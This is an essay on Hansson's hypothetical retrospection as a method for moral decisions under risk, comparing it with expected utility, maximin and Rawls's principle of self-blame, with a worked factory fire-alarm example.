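# Hypothetical retrospection as a method for decisions under risk

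## Risk, expected value and what happens after an accident

Hypothetical retrospection is a method for making moral decisions when nobody can know how things will turn out. Before choosing, the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible future, including those in which things went badly, and asks whether she could defend the choice given what she knew when she made it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed the method in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) and developed it in a book, *The Ethics of Risk* (2013).

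He meant it as an alternative to the usual method of risk analysis, which multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. His case against multiplying starts from the observation that once an accident has happened, hardly anybody repeats the calculation that made the risk look worth taking. Assessing that observation requires a few terms from decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's aims.

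### Risk and uncertainty

In everyday English, a risk is any possibility of something bad. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly. Someone decides "under risk" if she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, and "under uncertainty" if she knows the probabilities only partly or not at all. A bet on a fair die is a decision under risk. Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an engineer can treat a component's failure rate as known if the component has a long, well-documented history of use, but not if she has only experts' estimates for a new type of component.

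Decisions in which the probabilities are known exactly are rare. Hansson argued in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that, strictly speaking, they are textbook cases, where the reader may assume that the coin is fair. When an expert gives an exact probability, everyone else still has to consider that the expert may be wrong, and for a complex technology that possibility may account for most of the danger. Treating a decision as one under risk is therefore a simplification. It is often a sensible one, but anyone who cites a probability to defend a decision that led to an accident is relying on it.

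### Expected utility

Suppose that every possible outcome of an option has a number, its utility, for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of the option is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

$$EU(A) = p_1u_1 + p_2u_2 + \dots + p_nu_n$$

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A case by the philosopher Frank Jackson shows its appeal. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns +100 to a cure, −100 to death and +90 to partial relief. Drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and drug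 A has 90. So Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two would do the patient more good.

Risk analysts mostly apply the rule by counting deaths. In Hansson's example, a probability of 1 in 1,000 that 1,000 people will die comes to 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 expected death, and the analyst treats it as equivalent to one certain death. This equivalence holds only if each death adds the same amount of badness, however many others die with it. Someone who thinks a thousand deaths at once are more than a thousand times as bad as one can reject the equivalence and still use expected utility. Hansson concedes this in a footnote, but he is criticizing the additive version, which he says risk analysts use almost universally. That version rules out a common kind of caution, giving extra weight to avoiding larger disasters. Anyone who follows it must prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance that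 fifty people die (0.0005 expected deaths) to a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies (0.001).

The usual argument for the expected-value rule appeals to the long run. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance evens out over so many accidents, so a government that picks the lower figure will see about 100 fewer deaths a year. Hansson accepts this but denies that it carries over to single decisions about rare events. Compare a 0.001 probability of an event that kills fifty people with a 0.1 probability of one that kills one person. The first has the lower expected toll, 0.05 deaths against 0.1, but chance does not even out in a single choice, and the chooser does not know which option will leave fewer people dead. Applying the rule to a large group of similar decisions restores some of the averaging, but Hansson notes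 that no group is large enough in the case of nuclear war.

Another, more abstract argument is a mathematical proof that a person whose choices satisfy certain plausible consistency conditions chooses as though she were maximising the expectation of some utility function. That function need not count deaths additively, so the proof supports risk analysts' practice less than one might suppose.

### Maximin

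The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Jill would prescribe drug A on this rule too, because A's worst outcome is imperfect relief. But suppose drug B killed one patient in a million and cured all the others. B's expected utility would rise to 99.9998, well above A's 90, but its worst outcome would still be death, so a doctor following maximin would still prescribe A.

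The best-known dispute between the two rules is about whether probabilities are available. John Rawls asked which social order people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in it. He held that they would choose by maximin, making the worst position as good as possible. His argument depends on their knowing nothing about their chances. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier assumed that people in the same situation have a chance of holding each position equal to the share of the population that holds it. If a fifth are migrant workers, for example, each person has a 20 per cent chance of being one. Harsanyi held that people choosing with these probabilities would maximise expected utility.

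Hansson does not adopt maximin. He writes that in its standard form it leaves us "without resources for making use of probabilistic information", and much of what we know about dangers is probabilistic. Maximin does appeal to someone who wants a choice that will stand up after a disaster, since she has already done everything possible about the worst case.

### The instability argument

Hansson's objection to expected utility in the 2007 paper is that people justify a risk by it beforehand and drop it afterwards. In steps:

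1. An organisation that maximises expected utility will sometimes accept a small probability of a serious accident because the benefits outweigh it. The accident is already in the sum.
2. If the sum justified the risk, it still justifies it after the accident. The organisation could say that the accident was a foreseeable cost of a policy that is beneficial in total.
3. Organisations very seldom say this. A company responsible for an accident tends either to regret its shortcomings and agree that it should have done more, or to claim that somebody else was responsible.
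4. Accident investigators do not look for such a justification either. Their instructions are to find out what happened, why it happened and how to avoid a similar event. Whether the accident was defensible in an expected-utility calculation is not among their questions.
5. So the calculation looks much less satisfactory after a serious accident than it did before. In this "pragmatical sense", Hansson concludes, maximising expected utility is not a stable strategy.
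6. An adequate ethics of risk should be stable when serious accidents occur. Moral philosophers therefore cannot simply take over the risk analysts' model.

Steps 3 and 4 are factual claims with little evidence behind them. Hansson presents no survey of what companies say, and he cites the Swedish accident investigation authority's description of its own work for his claim about the boards.

Step 5 depends heavily on the word "pragmatical". An expected-utility theorist will point out that the calculation hasn't changed, because she takes the rule to apply to the evidence the chooser had at the time. If Jill's patient turns out to have a fatal allergy to drug A that no test could have revealed, prescribing A was still right, and its expected utility, given what Jill knew, is the same after the death as before. The verdict is stable in that formal sense, but people become less willing to defend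 it in public. The theorist can also distinguish, as philosophers do, between a criterion of right, which settles what one ought to do, and a decision procedure, which is a way of working it out. The calculation might be the correct criterion even if it makes a poor public justification.

### Why companies do not give the defence

A company has an ordinary motive for silence because defending its decision is expensive. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) starts from a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet suffered severe burns. Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's having explicitly weighed fire risks against the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy who was thrown from a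 van when its rear door opened in a crash. A new latch would have cost fifty cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi argues that jurors are likely to compare the fifty cents with the child's death and ignore the probability that the latch would ever matter.

He then tested the reaction on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. All of them considered a car accident, but the scenarios differed in whether the company had done a risk analysis and, if so, what kind. A sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. If the company had put a higher value on a life, as government agencies do, the jurors anchored on that number and raised the penalty.

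According to Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the big American car makers did detailed analyses of safety and cost in the 1970s and 1980s, but gave up the practice after the press vilified them and juries punished them for it. The most famous case involved an internal Ford memo on the Pinto. When General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, after thirteen documented deaths, the 315-page report it had commissioned did not mention any safety study.

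This explains step 3 without assuming a flaw in expected utility. It also shows that an apology is ambiguous evidence. A company that never analysed its ignition switch should have done more even by the standard of expected utility, so its admission of this does not support Hansson. The informative cases would be accidents that happened after a competent calculation had favoured taking the risk, but his general remark about companies does not distinguish these from cases of negligence.

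It is harder to say whether the jurors are biased. Some of their reaction may be hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found state judges less prone than the mock jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk and to the feeling that any risk above zero is too much. But Viscusi counts punishing a company for a sound cost-benefit analysis as a mistake. This assumes the disputed point, that cost and benefit are what matter. A juror might understand the arithmetic and still object that the company saved the money while somebody else's child ran the risk. The legal scholar Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising after the uproar over the Pinto.

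These data also give Hansson some support. The mock jurors heard about the company's risk calculation after the accident, and even a sound calculation did not help its case. The study therefore measured the instability that Hansson describes. Viscusi disputes what this instability means, but he and Hansson could agree that it occurs.

Some companies do give the defence. After a fatal crash in March 2018 in a car that was running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, the company conceded that Autopilot does not prevent all accidents but argued that it makes them much less likely. Its statement, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018), compared one death per 320 million miles in Teslas with Autopilot hardware with one per 86 million miles for all American vehicles, and added that nobody knows about the accidents that did not happen. This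 is close to the defence that Hansson says we seldom hear. It depends on its figures, though, and the first counts every car with the hardware, whether or not the system was switched on, while the second covers vehicles of every make. Tesla also cited a government finding that Autopilot cut crash rates by as much as 40 per cent, but a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) objected that the company and the regulator had both kept the underlying data from the public. One such case does not refute Hansson's "seldom", but it shows that companies can give the defence, at least where accidents are frequent enough for a total to be meaningful, which is not so for the operator of a plant that explodes once.

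Regulators are a better counterexample than Tesla. As Viscusi reported in 2015, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at $9.1 million and openly used that figure to decide which safety rules were worth their cost. The figure comes from wages. If workers accept an extra $910 a year for an added 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. An official who rejects a rule on these grounds knows that some people will die whom the rule would have saved, and she publishes her reasoning. But she does so before the deaths, when nobody can yet name the people who will die.

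The practice of accident boards is the weakest part of Hansson's evidence. A board can ask how to avoid a similar accident without believing that it should be avoided at any cost. Its task is to learn from the accident, and somebody else can weigh the cost of its recommendations. In the United States, for instance, agencies must assess the costs and benefits of every major regulation. Investigators never ask whether an accident was acceptable given the benefits of the activity, but this reflects how work is divided between offices and is very little evidence of what the answer would be.

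### Decision stability

The argument does not refute expected utility as an account of which choices are right. But it gives reason to expect that if someone takes a serious risk based only on an expected utility calculation and an accident happens, the people she has to answer to will not accept that justification, and she may no longer want to offer it herself. This is partly because of prejudice and fear of lawsuits and partly, in Hansson's view, because the calculation left out things those people have a right to raise, such as whether the victims consented and who benefited. We cannot tell from the instability alone how much each of these contributes.

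Hansson instead wants decision stability, meaning that a choice should still seem right to the person who made it, whatever happens afterwards. He argues that many severe accidents come from careless acts or omissions that are clearly indefensible once the accident has happened, and that people who considered them from that perspective in advance could act differently. He summarizes this for risk managers as "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens", and he thinks this would often guide them better than a cost-benefit analysis.

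Hansson requires that a choice be morally acceptable from each later standpoint, whichever future occurs. The chooser's continued confidence is not enough, because a company without shame could stand by anything it did, and its choices would still be stable.

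## The method step by step

People already use a simple form of the method. If a friend is about to drink too much, we tell him that he will regret it tomorrow, and that may stop him. Hansson calls this the foresight argument. It works because the effects of drinking are foreseeable for practical purposes, so he has only one future to consider. A decision about risk has several possible futures, and the decision-maker does not know which one will happen. Hypothetical retrospection applies the foresight argument to each of them.

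In a hypothetical retrospection, as Hansson defines it, the decision-maker imagines looking back on a decision from a later moment and evaluates it against its alternatives. She judges the choice by what she was justified in believing when she made it and by the moral values she holds while deliberating. The basic decision rule is to choose an alternative that is morally acceptable in every such retrospection.

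An alternative is an option the decision-maker can choose, and a branch is one possible course of events after she chooses it. Hansson follows a branch only up to a certain date, and the branch and date together make a viewpoint from which she looks back. She judges each alternative only from viewpoints in its own branches. "Acceptable" means permissible, not necessarily best, so several alternatives may pass, and she is then free to choose among them.

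### Listing the alternatives

The evaluation has to be comparative because choosing A always means choosing it instead of B, as Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, which turns the method into a computer program. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. There is nothing wrong with making the beauty product when it is considered alone, but by choosing it the company knowingly gives up an even chance of saving lives. If the company chooses the research and it fails, it saves nobody either, but it accepted that risk for a good reason and has nothing to reproach itself for.

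That verdict on the beauty product is severe. By the same reasoning, one could criticise almost any business for not doing medical research. Hansson's rule only covers whether a choice is permissible, and most people would say that making shampoo is permissible.

The result depends on which alternatives the decision-maker lists. If a factory owner never considers sprinklers, he cannot blame himself for not having bought them when he imagines a fire, though people hurt in a real fire would. Hansson's 2007 paper gives a procedure for finding viewpoints but none for finding alternatives, so a careless decision-maker could pass the test by comparing her choice only with worse ones.

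### Finding the branch that is hardest to defend

No one can look at every branch, so Hansson advises finding, for each alternative, the branch in which it would be hardest to defend. He calls this approach refutationist, since the decision-maker tries to refute each choice rather than collect reasons for it. If she can defend a choice in the branch where this is hardest, she can defend it in the others.

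The hardest branch to defend may be one without an accident. An expensive precaution, for example, is hardest to defend if nothing goes wrong, because the money then seems wasted.

In their 2023 summary, Kolker and colleagues say that the search should look for the *most probable* of the developments that are hard to defend. Hansson's 2007 principle refers only to the difficulty of defence. A search that began by discarding improbable branches could discard the rare disaster that the method is supposed to make people think about. The 2007 version keeps the disaster in, and the decision-maker can then argue, from inside that branch, that it was very improbable.

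The decision-maker should also consider what she may do later. According to Kolker and colleagues, Hansson sees no reason to leave out branches that depend on her own future choices, since people do not fully control what they will do. An owner who buys a fire alarm should therefore imagine a fire that breaks out after he has neglected to maintain it.

Hansson thinks there is usually a natural limit to how far ahead the decision-maker needs to look. The further ahead she looks, the less certain she can be about what difference her choice will make, so the branches differ less in value and it becomes harder to find one that counts against a particular alternative. He says this of "typical cases", and it is plausible for a factory but less so for buried nuclear waste, where people worry about a leak in the distant future. If she has to consider a time when she will be dead or unable to reason,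 Hansson suggests imagining an evaluator with the same moral standards. The procedure doesn't help with branches that nobody has thought of. Hansson accepts this, but replies that every decision rule has the same problem.

### Comparing at the same date

Suppose someone can choose between receiving 10,000 euros in one month and a lottery ticket that will be drawn in a year, with a 50 per cent chance of winning 30,000 euros and a 50 per cent chance of winning nothing. If she imagines looking back after one month, she compares money she has already received with a ticket that has not yet been drawn. Taking the ticket is hardest to defend if it loses, but after one month that cannot have happened yet. Hansson therefore sets every viewpoint one year ahead, when the result is known whichever alternative she chose.

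He does not say which she should choose. If she lost the draw, she could defend choosing the ticket by pointing out that it was worth 15,000 euros on average, unless she had known when she chose it that she would need the 10,000 euros for rent.

The rule about dates is one case of a more general rule that the decision-maker should, as far as possible, describe the branches of different alternatives in the same respects. Hansson draws an analogy with two opera performances, which are hard to rank if you have a sound recording of one and a silent film of the other. Similarly, it would be unfair to compare a fire alarm in the week after a fire with sprinklers in the week after their installation.

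### Judging the whole course of events

From each viewpoint, the decision-maker evaluates everything that has happened since the choice, including how the outcome came about. Suppose a factory owner knows that the alarm is broken and tells his workers that it works. There is no fire, and after two years he closes the building. Everyone is as well off as if he had told the truth, so he would find nothing wrong unless he judged the whole branch, including the lie, and not just the end state. Kolker and colleagues likewise say that a broken rule still counts if it was broken before the viewpoint. They add that Hansson understands consequences broadly enough to include people's intentions and who did what.

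Kolker and colleagues' own 2025 version looks back only from the end of each branch, which they describe as a simplification. This might understate earlier harms. For example, a fire in the second year might injure five workers, all of whom recover and receive compensation by the tenth. Someone looking back from the tenth year can list the injuries and still give them little weight. That is harder to do from the second year, when the five are in hospital.

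The judgement then takes the form "given what I then knew, I should have…" and never "given what I now know". Since the chooser did not know which branch would come about, she may refer to all the other branches when defending or criticising herself. Hansson illustrates this with two cases about a factory owner.

In one case, the owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a building that he will use only temporarily. The alarm never goes off before he gives up the building. He can still consider it right to have bought it, because when he decided, a fire was possible and the alarm could have saved lives.

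In the other, there is a fire, and the owner regrets not installing a much more expensive but highly efficient sprinkler system. Even so, he may think his decision was correct. It was much more probable that there would be no fire, and in that case the cost of the sprinklers would have prevented other investments.

The second defence, that the fire was improbable and prevention was expensive, is much like the one that Hansson said companies seldom offer after an accident. Hansson objected to a procedure in which only probability and cost count and a favourable sum settles the matter, but he never said that they are bad reasons. The owner here offers them as reasons to someone who may reject them, and whether they are good enough depends on the rest of the case, such as what the other investments were.

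### The factory with numbers

A numerical example makes it easier to see where calculation ends and moral judgement begins. The numbers here are invented and do not come from Hansson. Suppose the chance of a fire while the owner uses the building is 1 in 100. Without protection, a fire does harm of 500, in arbitrary units that cover both injuries and damage. An alarm costs 1 and reduces the harm to 100. Sprinklers cost 10 and reduce it to 20.

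| Alternative | Loss without fire | Loss with fire | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 500 | 5.0 |
| Alarm | 1 | 101 | 2.0 |
| Sprinklers | 10 | 30 | 10.2 |

The expected loss of the alarm, for example, is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2.0. Someone who minimises expected loss buys the alarm. Someone who follows maximin buys the sprinklers, because their worst loss, 30, is the smallest.

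In hypothetical retrospection, the owner considers each alternative in the branch where it is hardest to defend. For "no protection", this is the branch with a fire. There he has to admit that he knew a fire was possible and chose not to spend 1 to prevent harm of 400. He may point out that the branch without a fire was 99 times as probable. But he would have saved only 1 in that branch, which is a poor excuse to give to the people the alarm would have warned. The absence of a fire would not justify his choice either, because he would have made it with the same information and could only say that he was lucky.

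The alarm is also hardest to defend after a fire, because sprinklers would have kept the loss to 30 instead of 101. The owner can answer that the alarm prevented four fifths of the harm for a price of 1. Sprinklers would have prevented another 80, but they would have cost 9 more, a fire was very unlikely, and he needed the money elsewhere. If there is no fire, he can defend spending the 1 by pointing to the fire that might have happened. So he can defend the alarm in both branches.

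If he buys sprinklers, the hardest branch to defend is the one without a fire, in which he has spent 10 on equipment he never used. If he could easily afford it, he can defend this as he defended the alarm. Then both alternatives pass, and the rule allows him to buy the sprinklers although their expected loss is five times the alarm's. If the money had to come out of repairs to dangerous machines, the workers injured by those machines would have a good case against him, and the alarm might be the only alternative that passes.

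The table contains only arithmetic, but the verdicts on the three alternatives are moral judgements, as is the earlier decision to put injuries and damaged walls on one scale. The owner judges that saving 1 does not excuse leaving people without a warning, but that his other uses for the money do excuse leaving them without sprinklers. Someone who agreed with every figure could dispute the second judgement, particularly on learning that the owner kept the money for himself.

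With these figures, hypothetical retrospection and expected utility both permit the alarm, so the example does not yet distinguish them well. If the chance of a fire is instead 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.5 without protection and 1.1 with the alarm, so someone who minimises expected loss buys nothing, as she would at any chance below 1 in 400. After a fire she would have to tell the injured that she had saved 1, and that on average this was the better policy. Some people would accept this justification, but I doubt that many of the injured would.

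If the chance were one in a million, nearly everyone would accept it, since people don't expect a factory to protect its workers against dangers as unlikely as a meteorite strike. The defence becomes good enough somewhere between these cases, but the method does not determine where. Hansson allows probabilities as arguments but does not use them as weights in every decision, so no formula gives a threshold.

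The owner could also have done without the numbers. Kolker and colleagues retell Hansson's example of someone who can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses and loses, she gets nothing, but she can defend the toss because she had an even chance of something far better than an apple. She does not need to know how many apples the holiday is worth. Kolker and colleagues doubt that the question has an answer, since a thousand apples might not be any more tempting than a hundred.

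### Why look back at all

Hansson raises an obvious objection to his own method. If the decision-maker must judge by her present knowledge and values, she could simply think about the alternatives directly, without imagining herself in the future looking back. He answers that imagined hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, and can therefore change its result. He compares this with the effect of considering a decision from the position of the other people it concerns.

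In the factory example, choosing "No protection" was careless whether or not there was a fire, because the owner knew the same things in both branches. Imagining the fire gave him no new reason to buy an alarm, but it made the reason he already had harder to overlook. Hansson would add that an accident can prompt a further question, whether the chooser was justified in thinking it so improbable, and that she does well to ask this in advance. Even so, most of the benefit is psychological, and an experiment could test whether people decide better after such an exercise. The 2007 paper reports no such experiment, and Hansson says in it that he has no data from applications of the method.

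### What the method leaves to others

Hansson does not offer hypothetical retrospection as a complete moral theory. It gives the decision-maker a perspective from which to judge her decision and limits what she may claim to have known, but she must supply her own view of what is right. A utilitarian and someone who thinks that lying is always wrong can both use it, and they may reach different conclusions about the same factory.

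Rawls's theory has two main parts, a framework for reasoning called the original position and the principles of justice by which people can evaluate what they do. Hansson compares hypothetical retrospection only with the original position. Unlike the original position, hypothetical retrospection applies directly to the problem at hand instead of yielding rules for later use, and it asks people to imagine only situations that could really happen.

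The method also requires someone to have worked out what might happen. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson 2011) proposes a five-step procedure for assessing arguments about such effects. Hypothetical retrospection is the last step, after a search for possible dangers and benefits and a scientific evaluation of them.

The method is meant to apply widely. The 2007 paper is about moral argument in general and concentrates on decisions that affect people other than the decision-maker. *Reflecting on the Future* (Hansson 2013) begins with easier problems in which nobody's interests conflict, such as a risk that someone takes only for herself, or one that a group takes together, sharing the dangers and benefits equally. Later chapters deal with conflicts between people. The factory owner's decision is one of these harder problems, since he saves the money and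 his workers face the risk of fire. When he looks back, he has to consider their objections as arguments and imagine answering to them as well as to himself.

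## Rawls on acting so that one need never blame oneself

A person can also use imagined hindsight when she answers only to herself. Hansson names several philosophers who used it before him, and a principle of John Rawls's comes especially close to Hansson's method. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition), Rawls writes that a rational individual is "always to act so that he need never blame himself", however his plans finally work out. The principle is part of his account of what is good for a person, which he builds on the idea of a plan of life.

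### The plan of life

For Rawls, a person's good depends on the plan of life it would be rational for her to follow. Such a plan orders her main aims, such as a career and a family, and guides her more particular choices. It is vaguer about later years, and she fills in the details as she learns more about her circumstances and wants. If she may later want one of several things but does not know which, she should, other things equal, keep them all open. Rawls adds that even a decision to let things come as they may is in theory a plan, which may or may not be rational.

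A rational plan has to be consistent with some simple principles of choice. If a traveller can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and other things she wants to do as well, she should go to Paris. She should also go there if both cities would fulfil roughly the same wishes, but some are more likely to come true in Paris and none is less likely to. Principles like these rule out some plans but usually leave several. Her rational plan is the one she would choose from the remaining plans with "deliberative rationality", meaning after careful reflection and with full awareness of the relevant facts and consequences.

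### What Rawls took from Sidgwick

Rawls adapted deliberative rationality from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asks what we mean when we call something good for a person. We cannot simply mean that he desires it, because a man may desire champagne that he knows will disagree with him. He foresees the bad effects, but they are not "fore-felt", as Sidgwick puts it, so knowing about them weakens the desire too little.

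The absence of later regret also does not prove that a man acted for his own good. Some conduct leads people to prefer lesser goods to greater ones, and someone who remains a "contented pig" until death will never wish he had lived otherwise. Sidgwick therefore defines a man's good on the whole as what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Someone who makes this comparison before his preferences change can still see that another life would be better.

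Rawls applied this definition to the choice between plans. Both of Sidgwick's examples bear on Hansson's method. The champagne example shows why someone might need imagined hindsight. A factory owner may know the probability of a fire to three decimal places without that knowledge affecting him as it should. The contented pig resembles the shameless company that could stand by anything it did. A lack of self-criticism afterwards doesn't show that either of them chose well.

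Plato's *Protagoras*, which Hansson also names, offers an explanation of why foresight has so little force. Socrates compares distant pleasures and pains to objects that look smaller because they are far away, and he recommends measuring them instead of trusting appearances. Rawls agrees that distance in time is no reason to care less about something, although we may give it less weight if it is less likely to happen. Similarly, Hansson avoids looking into the far future because events there are more uncertain, not because they are distant.

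### What one may regret

Rawls calls the best plan for a person, the one she would choose with complete information, objectively rational. Usually she cannot know which plan that is. Her plan is subjectively rational if she does the best a rational person can with the information she has. Because deliberation takes time, it is rational to settle for a satisfactory plan once further thought would not be worth the effort.

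Suppose a man trains as a typesetter after making sensible inquiries, and ten years later new machines put an end to the trade. Rawls allows him to regret having followed this plan, and to regret his circumstances, such as growing up in a town with only two trades to choose from. Rawls even concedes that a person might wish never to have been born. But the typesetter has no cause for self-reproach, because he could not have known that another plan would be better. He would have cause if he had ignored warnings because he found it tedious to think about his future. Rawls sees nothing irrational in disliking deliberation, unless this dislike leads a person into trouble that he would admit he should have thought ahead to avoid.

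The word "need" is therefore important in Rawls's principle, because the typesetter may blame himself for years without having grounds to. Hansson mentions the principle in a footnote on ideas that others have expressed "in terms of regret-avoidance", then objects that someone can regret a decision that was right given what she knew. That is a fair objection to a rule of avoiding regret, but Rawls had already made the same exception.

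Rawls writes that the risks a person takes must be worthwhile, so that "should the worst happen that he had any reason to foresee" he can still affirm that his conduct was above criticism. Hansson similarly looks for the branch that is hardest to defend, but that branch need not be the worst one, as the example of the unused sprinklers showed.

Rawls does not explain here what makes a risk worthwhile, which matters when he applies the principle to justice. He argues that people in the original position cannot agree to a conception of justice that may lead them to reproach themselves if they end up badly off, and he thinks his own principles meet this requirement better than others. But suppose they follow Harsanyi and choose the society with the highest expected utility, and one of them turns out to be among the poorest. By Rawls's own standard, she has grounds to blame herself only if the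 gamble was not worth taking given what she knew, and Harsanyi would say it was. To answer him, Rawls needs another argument, such as his claim that people should not enter an agreement they might be unable to keep if the worst happened. One cannot apply a rule against choices for which one could rightly blame oneself without first knowing which choices those are, and Hansson's method has the same limitation.

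### From prudence to duties

Hansson's main change was to apply this kind of test to what people owe each other. Rawls's principle is about responsibility to oneself, although he compares it to a principle of right. He writes that the person at one time must not be able to complain about what she did at another.

Suppose the typesetter borrowed his sister's savings to open a workshop, which failed with the trade. He may have been fair to his later self but not to his sister. Rawls's full theory gives her some protection, since a rational plan must also be consistent with the principles of justice, but those principles come from another part of the theory. With Hansson's method, the typesetter considers her complaint when he imagines the workshop failing. He might tell her that the trade had looked secure. He would have a better defence if she had known the risk and lent the money for a share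 of the profits. He could also use the method for the part of the decision that concerns only himself.

Hansson also starts from a single decision, whereas Rawls assesses what a person does by how well it fits her plan for her whole life. This makes Hansson's method easier to use, and a board of directors, which has no life to plan, can use it as well. But a series of decisions that are each defensible may add up to something that is not. A father may have a good reason every weekend to work instead of visiting his children, and after ten years hardly know them. Rawls's idea of a plan covers this case, because he wants a person to see her activities as parts of one life. Hansson allows the father to consider a branch in which he goes on choosing as he does now, but his method covers the case only if the father thinks of that branch on one of those weekends.

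Someone who chose with the full information Rawls describes would know what each plan would lead to, so she would have no possible futures to compare. Hansson opens his 2007 paper by complaining that moral philosophers mostly discuss cases like this, where the consequences are known, and leave uncertainty to decision theorists. Decision theorists use only criteria of rationality, so nobody asks whether it is wrong to expose someone to a risk. Rawls does consider uncertainty when he describes subjectively rational plans, but he offers little guidance on finding one beyond doing the best one can. Hansson adds a way of searching the possible futures and a rule for cases in which no choice is defensible in all of them.

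The two proposals also have different purposes. Rawls gives a criterion of a person's good, so he can answer the objection that he would have people planning and calculating all the time. With great luck, he says, someone could live by spontaneous inclination just as deliberation would have recommended. Hansson cannot give this reply, because his method is a procedure and helps only people who go through it.

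Finally, Rawls and Hansson disagree about whether a person can always avoid blame. Rawls thinks that a person's conduct is above reproach if she acts with deliberative rationality, even if all her options are bad. Hansson doubts that people can always avoid blame in moral decisions. When the stakes are high and people's interests conflict, every alternative may be unacceptable in some branch, so even someone who chooses as well as she can may be open to blame.

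### Larmore's objection

In "The Idea of a Life Plan" (1999), the philosopher Charles Larmore rejects the idea of living by a plan. (Hansson's paper cites the essay but misprints his name as "Ladmore".) Larmore calls the idea "false to the human condition" and traces it back to Aristotle, who considered it extreme folly not to order one's life towards some end. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Autonomy of Morality*, a book that includes the essay, reports his conclusion that Rawls's theory of the good must be rejected because it rests on this idea.

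Larmore is more concerned with what people know about value than with how unpredictable the world is. Mintoff (2009), who defends life plans, notes that Larmore raises the argument that the world is too unpredictable for plans but does not endorse it, since a planner could choose aims that bad luck is unlikely to spoil. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Once in a Lifetime* (2019) identifies two arguments in Larmore's essay. The first is that some experiences, such as falling in love unexpectedly, are good partly because they are a surprise. They give a person reason to change her plans, so she could not have planned for them. The second is that people learn what is good for them by living, so anyone who plans a whole life does so with an incomplete idea of what would make it good.

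Larmore argues that a person may later wish she had followed a passion instead of weighing her options, because she now appreciates a good that she missed. He concludes, "We may rightly reproach ourselves for having been prudent at all." If he is right, a person can deliberate as well as possible and still have grounds for self-reproach, which Rawls denied.

Mintoff replies that a plan can be stable and still open to revision, so someone with a plan can be surprised and change course. He also thinks Larmore overrates surprise, because it is usually better to have known about something good from the start than to discover it late, however delightful the discovery. In a stable society, people can also learn from others' lives roughly what it is like to have children, for example, before deciding whether to have any. He thinks people make better decisions on the whole by considering their options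 than by following their passions. If a decision was beyond someone's skill through no fault of her own, she should not blame herself for it.

Mintoff concedes that an easy-going man may live well without a plan if he is lucky in his job and his marriage, and that planning a life is wise only for people who have real choices and live in a stable society. Larmore accepts plans that cover less than a whole life. Philosophical Disquisitions concludes that the two differ mostly in emphasis. That is fair about planning, but they do disagree about blame. Steinfath (2023) continues the criticism of planning in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life*, rejecting a "planning conception" of the future that he bases partly on Rawls.

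### Whether it touches single decisions

Most of Larmore's argument does not affect Hansson's method, which does not require a plan of life. A factory owner can choose a fire alarm without a settled view of what would make his life good, and he is unlikely to decide ten years later that burns are less bad than he thought.

The claim about blame is harder to set aside, because it could apply to any important decision. Suppose a woman turns down a job abroad after careful thought, and years later realises how much it would have meant to her to live in another country. Under Hansson's method, she is answerable only for what she had reason to believe at the time, so she has nothing to blame herself for. Larmore could answer that she was ignorant of a value, not a fact, and that ignorance of values is a weaker excuse. For example, we blame a father who neglected his children even if he had not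 yet realised that they mattered. But we blame him because he could and should have known that. If the woman could not have known what she was missing, it is hard to see what she did wrong, and Mintoff's reply seems right.

A person's values may also have changed since she made a decision. Bernard Williams complained that Rawls had ignored such changes. Williams also imagined a painter whose choice could be justified only by later success.

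Larmore's point about surprise reveals a possible bias in Hansson's search. The woman can easily picture being lonely abroad, but she can't picture a friend she has not met, so staying at home may seem easier to defend than it is. People who move usually find something good they did not expect, and she can correct for the bias by counting this as a reason to go. That is reasonable when she bears the risk herself, but if other people bear it, the hope of some unspecified benefit is a poor defence to offer them after an accident.

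## Regret and how it differs from judging a choice indefensible

In an example of Hansson's, a man declines to put his savings into a high-risk company. Six months later the company has boomed and made its shareholders rich. The man may regret not investing but still recognise that he did the right thing, given what he knew. Hansson concludes that predicted regret is a bad guide to decisions. He thinks several earlier writers came close to his method but backed away from it because choosing in order to avoid regret seemed implausible to them.

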